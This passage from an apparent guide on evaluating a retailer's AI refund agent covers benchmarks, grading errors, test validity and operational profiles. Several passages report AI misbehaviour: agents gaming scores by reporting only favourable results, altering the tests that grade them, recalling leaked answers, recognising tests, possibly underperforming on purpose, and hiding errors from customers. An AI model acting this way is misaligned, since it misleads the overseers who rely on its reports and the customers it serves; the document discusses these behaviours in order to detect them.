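A demonstration tests more than a quiz, because the agent has to find the order, apply the policy and send the money. But a vendor can easily stage one. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of at least one flawless run in three attempts, and the vendor needs to show only that run. The retailer can make the demonstration more informative by bringing its own requests. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so an agent that handles "I would like to return these shoes" may fail on "shoes dont fit, money back pls".

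Nica and colleagues point out that when coursework is unsupervised, it is hard for an examiner to know how much of the work is the candidate's own. The same problem arises with an AI agent, so a retailer at a vendor's demonstration should ask whether a person corrected anything along the way and whether the agent had already seen the request.

Repeated runs give an estimate of how often the agent fails, though a vendor can still choose favorable requests, discard bad runs or grade generously. An independent tester has less reason to do any of this, but may not know the retailer's customers. Even a careful tester who writes 500 tidy requests may get a worse estimate than a vendor who uses 500 real ones.

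An audited record of real work is the strongest evidence because actual customers wrote the requests. The auditor must check a sample of outcomes against the orders and payments, since copying the agent's own "completed" statuses would add nothing. However, in medicine, according to Nica and colleagues, assessors of real work vary, get few chances to observe it directly and may be biased. The retailer also has no such record of its own until the agent has handled live requests, either for real or in shadow mode, where software records the agent's actions without carrying them out. Another shop's record is useful, but that shop's customers and returns policy may be quite different.

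### AgentStripes

An assessor can also examine how well the developers built the agent. AgentStripes, an eight-level scale by Naik and colleagues, does this for one released version of an agent at a time. It covers 40 "capabilities" in 12 areas, though most are properties of the design, such as a limit on how long a run can continue. The assessor rates each one 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong), and uses a separate grade to record how they know.

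One of the 40 is that the agent never hides an error. Naik and colleagues illustrate the danger with a refund call that times out while the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. Suppose the manual for the retailer's agent describes an excellent way of handling timeouts. The rating is 3, but the evidence is only documentation. If the assessor finds the same mechanism in the code, the rating stays at 3 and the evidence grade goes up. The two combine in a simple formula:

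credit for a property = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit

The entries below give the credit for each kind of evidence and the highest overall level allowed when that kind is the weakest evidence for the agent's main safety behaviours.

| Evidence | Credit | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 | 2 stripes |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 stripes |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 stripes |
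| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 stripes |
| Runs in the assessor's sandbox, a closed test environment | 1.00 | 6 stripes |
| Testing independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 stripes |

The excellent timeout mechanism therefore earns a credit of 0.50 when it is documented and 0.70 when it is implemented in code. The overall score, out of 100, is a weighted average of the credits, with a high-severity property counting three times as much as a low-severity one. Every 12.5 points earns a stripe, up to seven.

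Multiplying the rating by the evidence value lets a high rating make up for weak evidence. A mechanism rated strong that appears only in the manual scores 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for one rated adequate that appears in the code. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score.

Three gates then limit what the score can buy:

- **Basics.** An agent gets no stripes if its purpose has no documentation, nobody else can run it, its tools have no descriptions or its developers have published a secret key.
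- **Safety.** An agent stays at one stripe if any of up to six properties falls below "adequate". These include limits on runs, honest reporting of errors, and control over actions with real consequences.
- **Demonstration.** An agent stays at two stripes until someone has shown its safety behaviours in actual runs.

The final level is the number of stripes the score earns or the lowest limit set by a gate, whichever is lower. In a worked example, an invented agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but a gate limits it to two because nobody has shown its safety behaviours in a run.

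The demonstration gate exists because code can contain a safeguard that never operates. For example, a setting may switch off an approval step in production, and only a run would reveal this. For a demonstration to count, Naik and colleagues require the assessor to repeat every scenario at least five times and the agent to pass every time. Tests of error reporting must include at least ten deliberate faults. Tests with hostile instructions hidden in messages or documents must include at least twenty cases that the developer hasn't seen.

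In the trial on 30 public projects, three language-model judges, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, read documentation and code from each project. The levels were not based on runs, so no release could receive more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The level of the other 12 could not be decided because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. They saw a median of 11 files per project, and the median project had more than 130.

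This selection of files had a large effect on the levels assigned. A new panel that judged the same evidence mostly gave the same levels. When the evidence changed, 11 of 22 levels matched, which was no better than chance once Naik and colleagues allowed for how common each level was. Three judges who agree may therefore all have read the same unrepresentative files. Software confirmed that 99% of the judges' quotations were in the cited files, but nobody has checked whether the quotations supported the ratings.

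The levels are not yet strong evidence of competence. Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and lowering the safety gate's threshold from 2 to 1 would have changed 13 of the 30 results. They also revised the rules after seeing results from the same projects. Nobody has shown that agents with more stripes fail less often, although Naik and colleagues propose a study to test this.

Even a validated AgentStripes level would not settle the retailer's claim, because the method rates engineering more than task performance. An agent could earn seven stripes and still misread the clause about sale items. Naik and colleagues say that a level is not meant for deciding whether to accept an agent for deployment. The retailer could still use the list of properties to look for faults, and it should copy the practice of recording a rating and its evidence separately.

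### Recording "not shown"

The 12 undecided projects raise the problem of how to record missing evidence. Under earlier rules, AgentStripes ignored any gate property that the judges couldn't assess, and no project was at zero stripes. The revised rules report a range and use its lower end as the headline, which put nine projects at zero even though the judges had not found any of the basic properties absent in them. A reader who saw only the headline would think the projects had failed, so Naik and colleagues require the range to appear with it.

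They also plan to distinguish material the judges never saw from material that a search of the whole release did not find. Only the second would count against the agent, because the first is a shortcoming of the assessment.

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, draw a similar distinction for agents that office workers build without engineers. They describe one in an aerospace company's legal department, where nobody could say how the company would detect a fault in the agent or who would get the alert. They propose a readiness contract, which lists the minimum conditions an agent must meet to be treated as operational. It might require reachable sources, tools that return the expected fields and a named owner.

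Levy and Berger list a check that permissions are still active separately from a check of outputs on representative requests. The refund agent could pass every permission check and still pay the wrong people.

Levy and Berger's prototype auditor is built on a language model. If a source document is missing, it records a confirmed finding and labels the agent not ready. If it can't determine whether a source is up to date, it records readiness as unknown. If the vendor's settings can't be inspected, it records them as not externally verifiable and lists the evidence it would need. The auditor gave the expected answer in all six test scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote those scenarios themselves, so the trial shows only that the labels are workable.

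Collapsing these labels into pass and fail creates bad incentives. If the retailer treats "unknown" as a pass, a vendor gains by withholding information. If it treats "unknown" as a fail, it may reject a good agent because its own assessor ran out of time. Suppose the retailer has tried version 1.3 on 200 representative requests. Its record could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Entry |
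|---|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 5% of transactions | 4 failures in 200, upper confidence bound about 4.5% | Shown |
| Fails seriously in fewer than 1% | No serious failures in 200, upper confidence bound about 1.5% | Not shown: too few runs |
| Hands over at most 20% of requests | 70 handovers in 200 | Shown to fail |
| Handles gift returns | No gift returns in the test | Not shown: nobody has tried |
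| Runs on the model the vendor named | The vendor's statement only | Not shown: the retailer can't inspect it |

*Illustrative entries for the invented refund agent.*

The retailer can't rely on any of the last four parts yet. The handover rate needs a repair, and the limit on serious failures needs about 100 more representative runs with no serious failure. Gift returns need a separate test. To confirm the model's identity, the retailer needs access or a contract term that the vendor may refuse.

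## Building test tasks and grading them correctly

To try version 1.3 on hundreds of requests, the retailer needs a place where the agent can pay refunds without moving real money. It also needs a dependable way to decide whether each run succeeded, because a small grading mistake can change the verdict. Version 1.3 failed 4 of its 200 runs, which put the upper confidence bound at about 4.5%, just under the 5% limit. If the grader overlooked one failure, the true count is 5, the bound is about 5.2%, and the retailer hasn't shown that the agent meets the limit. (All the retailer's figures are again illustrative.)

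### A test shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a good model to copy. It tests customer-service agents and comes from researchers at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. It has two versions, an airline and an online shop. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can't see the database directly, but it has 15 tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that returns delivered items. Seven of the tools change the database. The agent also gets a written policy under which, for example, an order can be exchanged only after delivery.

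The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, it gets an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin, and the agent must work out how many bags to charge for, because the booking tool accepts any number.

When the retailer copies its tools for testing, the copies should enforce exactly the rules that the real tools enforce. Its payment software blocks refunds over $200, so the test copy should block them too. "Never refund an order under fraud review" is only an instruction, so the test copy must let the agent break it. Otherwise the retailer couldn't count how often the agent breaks that rule.

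A second language model plays the customer. It follows a script hidden from the agent and can't see the agent's tool calls. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

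Software grades the run when the conversation ends. The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

score = database check × reply check

The database check passes if the final database is identical to the expected one. For Mei Davis, the only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The reply check passes if the agent's messages contain the figures she asked for, 54.04 and 41.64. Because the score is the product of the two checks, an agent fails the run if it promises a refund but never issues it, or if it makes the right change but doesn't tell her both amounts.

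The agent may word its messages however it likes and look up whatever it needs, but each run has to start from a fresh copy of the database. If a refund from Monday's run were still in the database on Tuesday, the same request would no longer be eligible, and the agent would fail the test for correctly refusing it.

Writing a task with exactly one correct outcome takes patience. If the script doesn't say which card the customer prefers, the customer may pick a different one each time, and the final database will differ even if the agent makes no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a script, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity and repeated the process. They then ran every retail task at least 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never passed.

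Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per run of a retail task in 2024, including the simulated customer, so 200 runs at that price would cost $122. The retailer will spend far more on writing tasks and checking grades.

### What the final state leaves out

Yao and colleagues warn that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. The agent might process the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but produces the expected database. Similarly, the refund agent could read a stranger's address aloud and still leave every order and payment correct. The retailer needs the log of the agent's steps to detect these failures.

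Agents can also make extra changes in places that the grader doesn't compare. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks that checks for unauthorised changes as well as success. In one task, the agent is asked to forward Alice's email, but the thread contains two with the same subject, so an agent that forwards either without asking is guessing. In another, the agent is asked to move a meeting that includes people outside the company, and it might send them invitations nobody asked for. The retailer could write similar tests using two orders for the same shoes, or a return where the agent might also cancel a subscription.

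Most of an agent's steps are lookups, which are less likely to do damage than steps that change data. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) compared three models' runs on τ-bench with the expected actions. Each extra or missing step that changed the database cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19% at most. The gap is partly due to the grading, which automatically fails any run that makes a wrong change to the database. It still makes sense for human reviewers to read the steps that change something before the lookups.

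The simulated customer is another weak point. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users. Yao and colleagues had acknowledged that their simulated customers make mistakes, such as accepting the lamp an agent recommends without checking its features, but said that real customers do too. This justifies the simulation only if its mistakes resemble those of real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests this by having people play the customers on τ-bench's 165 tasks, with the same agent and scoring. The retailer can do the same on a small scale by asking staff to play some of the customers in its tests.

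### Task validity and outcome validity

A test shop with all these parts can still give misleading scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. **Task validity** means that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. **Outcome validity** means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

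Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the agent follows the policy's clause that sale items aren't refundable. If the customer mentions this rule, an agent that never read the policy can pass, so the task lacks task validity. If the agent correctly refuses a refund but the grader only accepts runs that issue one, the grading lacks outcome validity.

Removing the written policy from the agent's instructions and rerunning the tests is a useful check on task validity. When Yao and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of its retail passes evidently needed common sense and not the policy. If the refund agent scores almost as well without the returns policy, the retailer has not yet tested whether the agent follows it.

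For task validity, Zhu and colleagues' checks cover the tools, the environment and the answer key. The assessor should:

- state which versions of the tools the agent has, and stop the test if an outside service goes down;
- clear away everything left over from the previous task;
- keep the agent away from the answers;
- freeze the environment, so that next month's test is the same as this month's;
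- confirm that each answer is right and each task possible, ideally with a program that solves it automatically;
- investigate odd patterns, such as an agent that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones.

The checks for outcome validity depend on the grading method. A program that searches a reply for "$54.04" should also accept "54 dollars and 4 cents". It should reject "I can't refund $54.04" and any reply that lists every possible amount. A program that compares databases should accept every correct final state and check whether the agent changed records it had no reason to touch. If a language model does the grading, the assessor needs evidence that it is accurate, grades the same reply consistently and resists text written to manipulate it.

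Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that they repaired separately.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
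| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent could alter the tests that would grade it | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, programming | The tests varied too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, security | The grader counted an attack command that never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena, web browsing | The grader accepted padded or empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
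| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites had changed since the tests were written | 28 points too low |

*Faults and effects as Zhu and colleagues report them.*

A refund test could easily have the same fault as τ-bench. In 38% of the τ-bench airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes. That agent scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this fault.

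Zhu, Jin and colleagues classify the fault inconsistently in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Their introduction treats it as a failure of task validity, because an agent that does nothing has no knowledge of ticket rules, but their detailed findings list it under outcome validity, which covers grading. Their checklist's website gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Fixing the fault matters more than classifying it. The retailer's agent could be required to record each refusal with the policy clause that justifies it, so that an agent that did nothing would leave no record.

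Before testing the real agent, the retailer should run a few deliberately useless ones: one that does nothing, one that pays whatever the customer asks for, and one that hands everything to staff. The retailer can work out in advance which tasks each should pass. If the agent that always pays passes a task where the policy forbids payment, the grader is broken.

### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can also contradict the policy it is supposed to apply. τ-bench's retail policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, but Cuadron and colleagues found a task whose key required exchanging an item for itself. In an airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight although the customer hadn't changed or cancelled the booking, which the policy requires first. An agent can pass these tasks only by breaking the policy in the same way as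 the key.

Rabanser and colleagues, crediting Cuadron and colleagues, report that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, which describes the cleaned set of 26, lists wrong passenger details, vague requests, and travel dates that had already passed among the reasons for removal. On the clean tasks, models' accuracy rose significantly, and so did the match between their stated confidence and their results. An agent looks overconfident when it is right but a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* explains that the company has since repaired the airline, retail and telecom tasks using fixes from outside audits and other contributors. Old and new scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

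Careful review reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model reads a bug report, changes the code and passes if hidden tests succeed. OpenAI had three experts review every candidate problem before publishing the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

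OpenAI picked the 138 problems that were hardest for its model, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full set of 500. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set even if all the others are sound. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

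Auditing only the failures biases scores upward, because it catches tests that are too strict but misses those that are too lenient. The retailer should therefore also review some tasks that its agent always passes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The other 445 tasks did not get the same review, so the true share could be higher.

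Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected good solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best published score was 80.3%. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score must come from passes on broken tasks.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with perfect tasks, the grader will sometimes mark a run wrongly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts reviewed 496 graded runs from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official grade on 92 (18.5%). Vaghasiya and colleagues promote their own benchmark, so they have a reason to find fault with others. But even a quarter of that error rate would be a problem for a retailer measuring failures against limits of 5% and 1%.

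Suppose that the refund agent truly fails in 2% of trials. The grader misses 20% of those failures and wrongly fails 3% of the successes. Over 10,000 trials, the expected results are:

| | Marked as failure | Marked as success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| True successes | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

*Illustrative figures for the invented refund agent.*

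The grader reports a failure rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 2%, and about 65% of the reported failures are false. It is much more accurate on successes than on failures, but there are 49 successes for every failure, so even a small error rate on successes produces most of the reported failures. Engineers investigating these reports would spend about two thirds of their time looking for faults that don't exist, and they might change correct behaviour until the grader accepted it.

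If *p* is the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the grader misses and *f* the share of successes that it wrongly fails, then

reported rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With these error rates, the grader's two kinds of error cancel out when an agent's true failure rate is about 13%. Below that, the grader overstates the failure rate. Above that, it misses more failures than it falsely reports, so an agent that fails 30% of the time appears to fail 26% of the time.

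The retailer can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate from the reported one:

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives (4.54% − 3%) ÷ 0.77, or 2%. The answer is very sensitive to *f*. If the retailer believed that the grader wrongly failed 2% of successes instead of 3%, it would calculate a true failure rate of 3.3%, and if it believed 4%, it would calculate 0.7%. Correcting the total therefore does not remove the need to check individual grades, especially for serious failures. A grader that wrongly reported a serious failure in 3% of good runs would make the 1% limit impossible to meet.

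### Calibrating the grader

A program can check facts that need no judgement, such as whether the right customer received the right amount, and it will give the same answer every time. It can't easily tell whether a refusal was clear, so a language model or a person has to assess that. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend checking the facts by program first, using a model only for the rest, and not letting the model's grade overturn a failed check. Their grader, built this way, agreed with experts 95.5% of the time.

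Relying on a model for all grading can produce unstable scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that 23 evaluations of one set-up on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that uses a model as judge, produced scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%.

The retailer calibrates its grader by comparing the grader's results with grades from people who know the returns policy. More than one person should review each case, and each should form a view before seeing the grader's result. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers judged each task independently before consulting the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

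Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 trials with the grader described above and gets 45 reported failures. Reviewers check all 45 and confirm that 16 are real. This removes the false failures, but the 955 passes may still include real failures, so the reviewers also check 200 passes chosen at random. On average, about four of the 955 passes are real failures, and a sample of 200 has a 39% chance of missing all four.

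Finding no failures among the 200 therefore doesn't rule them out, but it does limit how many there are likely to be. With 95% confidence, at most about 1.5% of the passes are wrong, which is about 14 runs. The 1,000 trials thus contain between 16 and about 30 failures, a rate of 1.6% to 3%. That range is far more useful than the grader's 4.5%, though the retailer still has to allow for chance in which requests it tested.

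The review time is manageable. Vaghasiya and colleagues' three reviewers spent a combined 10.8 minutes on each task. At that pace, 245 reviews take 44 hours, about a week's work for one person.

Because real failures are rare, the retailer may also want to plant some. An assessor could take 100 good runs, change the recipient or the amount in each record, and count how many the grader catches. This measures the miss rate directly, although planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones. The retailer should then keep the grader unchanged during the acceptance test and recalibrate it after any later change.

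### Scores that are too high

A correct grade can still mislead if the agent passed for a reason that won't apply in use, such as having seen the task during training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

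Most of this risk comes from published tests, but a vendor who receives the retailer's private requests can also tune the agent to them. The retailer should give the vendor one set of requests for practice and keep a separate set for the acceptance test. If it uses the test results to improve the agent, it needs new requests for the next test.

Agents can also game the score. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve scientific models and report the resulting scores. In a pilot, agents severely gamed the score on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only favourable results. Zhong and colleagues then withheld the test data, gave the scoring to a separate agent and had a third agent audit each run. The auditors correctly flagged every known case from the pilot and found no gaming in the main study. The tasks had also changed, so these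 safeguards may not fully explain the improvement.

The same separation suits the retailer. The refund agent should have no access to the answer key, the grader or the simulated customer's script.

If a shortcut turns up anyway, the retailer has to decide how to count the runs that used it. Suppose that in 200 runs the agent passes 180 properly, fails 8, and passes 12 because it came across the expected answers. The failure rate is 4% if those 12 runs count as successes, 4.3% if the retailer leaves them out, and 10% if they count as failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR gave three horizons, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures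 robust.

The agent won't have an answer key when it serves real customers, so the 12 runs are no evidence that it can do the work. The retailer should count them as failures until it has fixed the leak and rerun the tasks.

### Recognising a test

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. While working on the problem with the undisclosed parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This remark shows that a model can take the grader into account, though not that GPT-5.2 would have acted differently outside a test. A refund agent that took the grader into account might be more careful in the test than with customers.

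Test shops often contain obvious signs that they are fake, such as customers named "Test User 7" or orders from years ago. The retailer can fill the test database with realistic records and current dates. It can also compare test results with results in shadow mode, where the requests come from real customers. If the agent does much worse in shadow mode on similar requests, the test score is probably too high, whatever the cause.

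An agent that deliberately performed poorly would score below its true ability, and the score alone can't show whether it was unable to do the task or didn't try. For ordinary refunds, this would probably lead the retailer to reject an agent it could have used. The danger is greater when a low score is reassuring. If the agent fails to exceed its refund limit in a test, that doesn't prove it can't, so the retailer should keep the $200 limit in the payment software regardless of the result.

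### Testing the version that will run

More ordinary problems, such as missing documents or thin instructions, can also lower a score. Without changing the models, Zhong and colleagues gave their agents extra written guidance on generating ideas, managing experiments and working through checklists. The average improvement the agents achieved rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for OpenAI's Codex.

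Sierra's newer tests show that agents' scores depend heavily on the test conditions. In a simulated bank with 698 internal documents, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks when it had to find the relevant documents itself and about 40% when it was given them. On customer-service tasks, reasoning models complete about 85% in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. The text and voice agents use different models, so the format doesn't explain the whole difference, but the text score would still be a poor guide for a retailer planning a telephone service.

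In September 2026, ARC Prize reported an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when run with ARC Prize's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text available to it at each step).

Both figures are correct. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the fair comparison between models because every model gets the same software. A company that planned to run Astra with OpenAI's features would care more about the 99.9%. Even a change to the tester's own software can make scores hard to compare over time, which is presumably why Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its set-up in February 2026.

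The retailer wants to know how often its refund agent will fail, so it should test the exact configuration it will deploy. If the vendor's demonstration used a larger model or a second agent that checked each payment, the result applies only if the retailer will use the same setup. Some differences between the test and deployment will remain, because test payments don't move money and some customers are simulated. The retailer should list these differences beside the result.

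## Matching the tests to real transactions

The failure rate the retailer measures depends on which requests it tests, so the rate can be misleading even if the retailer tests the exact configuration it will deploy and grades every run correctly. Suppose the refund agent receives four kinds of request and fails on each at a different rate.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Ordinary share | Failures in an ordinary month | December share | Failures in December |
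|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes that don't fit | 2% | 70% | 140 | 50% | 100 |
| Faulty or damaged items | 5% | 20% | 100 | 25% | 125 |
| Missing parcels | 20% | 8% | 160 | 15% | 300 |
| Gift returns | 40% | 2% | 80 | 10% | 400 |
| All requests | | 100% | 480 (4.8%) | 100% | 925 (9.25%) |

*Illustrative figures for the invented refund agent, at 10,000 requests a month.*

In an ordinary month the agent fails in 4.8% of transactions, just under the 5% at which automation breaks even. A tester who ran the same number of trials for each kind of transaction would get the average of the four failure rates, 16.75%, and would reject the agent. In December more parcels go missing and customers start returning unwanted presents, so the failure rate rises to 9.25%. Automation saves $4 per transaction and each failure costs $80, so the retailer gains $1,600 in the ordinary month and loses $34,000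 in December.

These rates are compatible with the earlier test, in which version 1.3 failed 4 of 200 requests, because that test contained no gift returns. Without gifts, the agent's true failure rate is about 4.1%. This is below the 4.5% upper bound, so the bound was correct for the kinds of requests the retailer tested, but it didn't apply to gift returns. A random sample of 200 requests from the ordinary mix would include at least one gift return 98% of the time, so the retailer probably took its sample from weeks when very few customers were returning gifts.

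### Musa's operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, and two co-authors introduced the operational profile to address it in a 1987 book. Musa (1996) recalls in *The Operational Profile* that they wanted testing to be as realistic as possible and reliability measurements to reflect that realism.

Musa gives the example, in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, of a telephone service that forwards its subscribers' calls to other numbers. The testers have 500 test cases to allocate, and they give 17% of them, or 85, to processing fax calls. When they run the cases together, they pick operations at random in line with the profile. Musa suggests counting failures per "natural unit", such as a telephone call or a transaction, because customers care about those more directly than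 about hours of running time.

He reports that AT&T applied his methods to two releases of a switchboard system and that customers' problem reports fell by a factor of ten. This is the inventor's own account, and it doesn't show how much the profile contributed, because the methods included much more than a profile.

The GPT-4o scores mentioned earlier, 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, come from an attempt to apply Musa's idea to language models. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduce HIP-LLM, a method that combines test results with an operational profile and a range of prior beliefs. The easier test, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the harder one, RACE-H, asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The researchers estimated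 reliability for different assumed shares of RACE-H questions. A simple weighted average of the two scores falls as that share rises.

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

*Percentage of correct answers, calculated from the scores that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report.*

A company that required 80% would accept GPT-4o with the easiest mix and reject it with the other two, but it would accept Sonnet 4.5 with all three. Sonnet's scores on the two tests are close (90% and 84%), so the company needs to know much less about its users before choosing the model.

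Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose these mixes for illustration and had no data on what real users ask. The 55.2% score also looks doubtful. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company, scored 82% on RACE-H, and the paper describes one of its graphs as showing GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o mini on that test. The arithmetic works with any two unequal scores, but the 55.2% is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

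### Finding faults and estimating how often they matter

The equal-weight test that gave a 16.75% failure rate would be a good test for finding faults. With 100 trials of each kind, it produces about 67 failures for engineers to study, 40 of them on gift returns. A random sample of 400 ordinary requests would produce about 19 failures, only three of them on gift returns.

Zhao compares fault-finding tests to driving lessons and acceptance tests to driving examinations. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and a fault-finding tester similarly picks requests that are likely to make the agent fail, so that somebody can repair the fault. An acceptance test should estimate how often the agent will fail in use, much as an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner can drive. Many public benchmarks consist of tasks that researchers chose for their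 difficulty, so a low score may be a poor guide to how well the agent will handle a user's easy requests.

The classic evidence that these purposes differ comes from IBM. *Software Metrics Programs*, a guide from Queen Mary University of London, describes a 1983 study in which Ed Adams compared faults with failures in nine large systems over many years. A fault is a defect in the software, which causes a failure only under certain conditions. About 34% of the known faults in each system caused a failure, on average, less than once in 5,000 years of use. Thousands of customers ran these systems for several years, so a fault that rare would probably cause one failure, for one customer. Faults that caused a failure more often than once in five years made up less than 2% of the total.

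Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

Suppose testers of a refund agent find 100 faults that each spoil one request in 100,000, and one fault that spoils one in 200. At 10,000 requests a month, the 100 rare faults together cause 10 failures a month and the common one causes 50. A vendor that has fixed 100 faults may therefore have improved the service very little. A long list of faults also doesn't prove that an agent is bad, because the testers may just have looked hard. *Software Metrics Programs* gives the example of a telecommunications system in which about 80% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards.

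The retailer shouldn't take this too far. Adams's customers weren't trying to trigger the faults, but a fraudster who discovers that the agent pays twice when asked in a particular way will ask that way every day and may tell his friends. The old rate of one in 100,000 will then no longer apply. The retailer should therefore repair any fault that an outsider could profit from, however rare it is in the log, and any fault whose consequences it can't accept even once.

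### From a log to a profile

For the acceptance test, the retailer needs the operational profile of its own customers. The obvious source is its log of past requests, since staff have handled refunds for years. Musa found that engineers often didn't know how much usage data the business side of their company already had.

The log should cover every kind of request the agent will receive. If the retailer exports only the requests that ended in a payment, it leaves out all the refusals, where a policy is hardest to apply. If it exports only October's requests, it leaves out the Christmas period. The retailer should also group messages about the same transaction. Otherwise a customer who writes six times about one missing parcel will count as six requests, and the profile will overstate the share of missing parcels.

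Next, the retailer divides the log into kinds. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recommends using features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and whether the evidence it needs is available. Requests of the same kind should be about equally hard, so that the failure rate for that kind doesn't depend much on which ones the tester picks. For example, it is useful to divide refunds by whether the person asking is the person who paid, because a gift recipient has no order in her own name and shouldn't receive a payment to her own card just because she asks.

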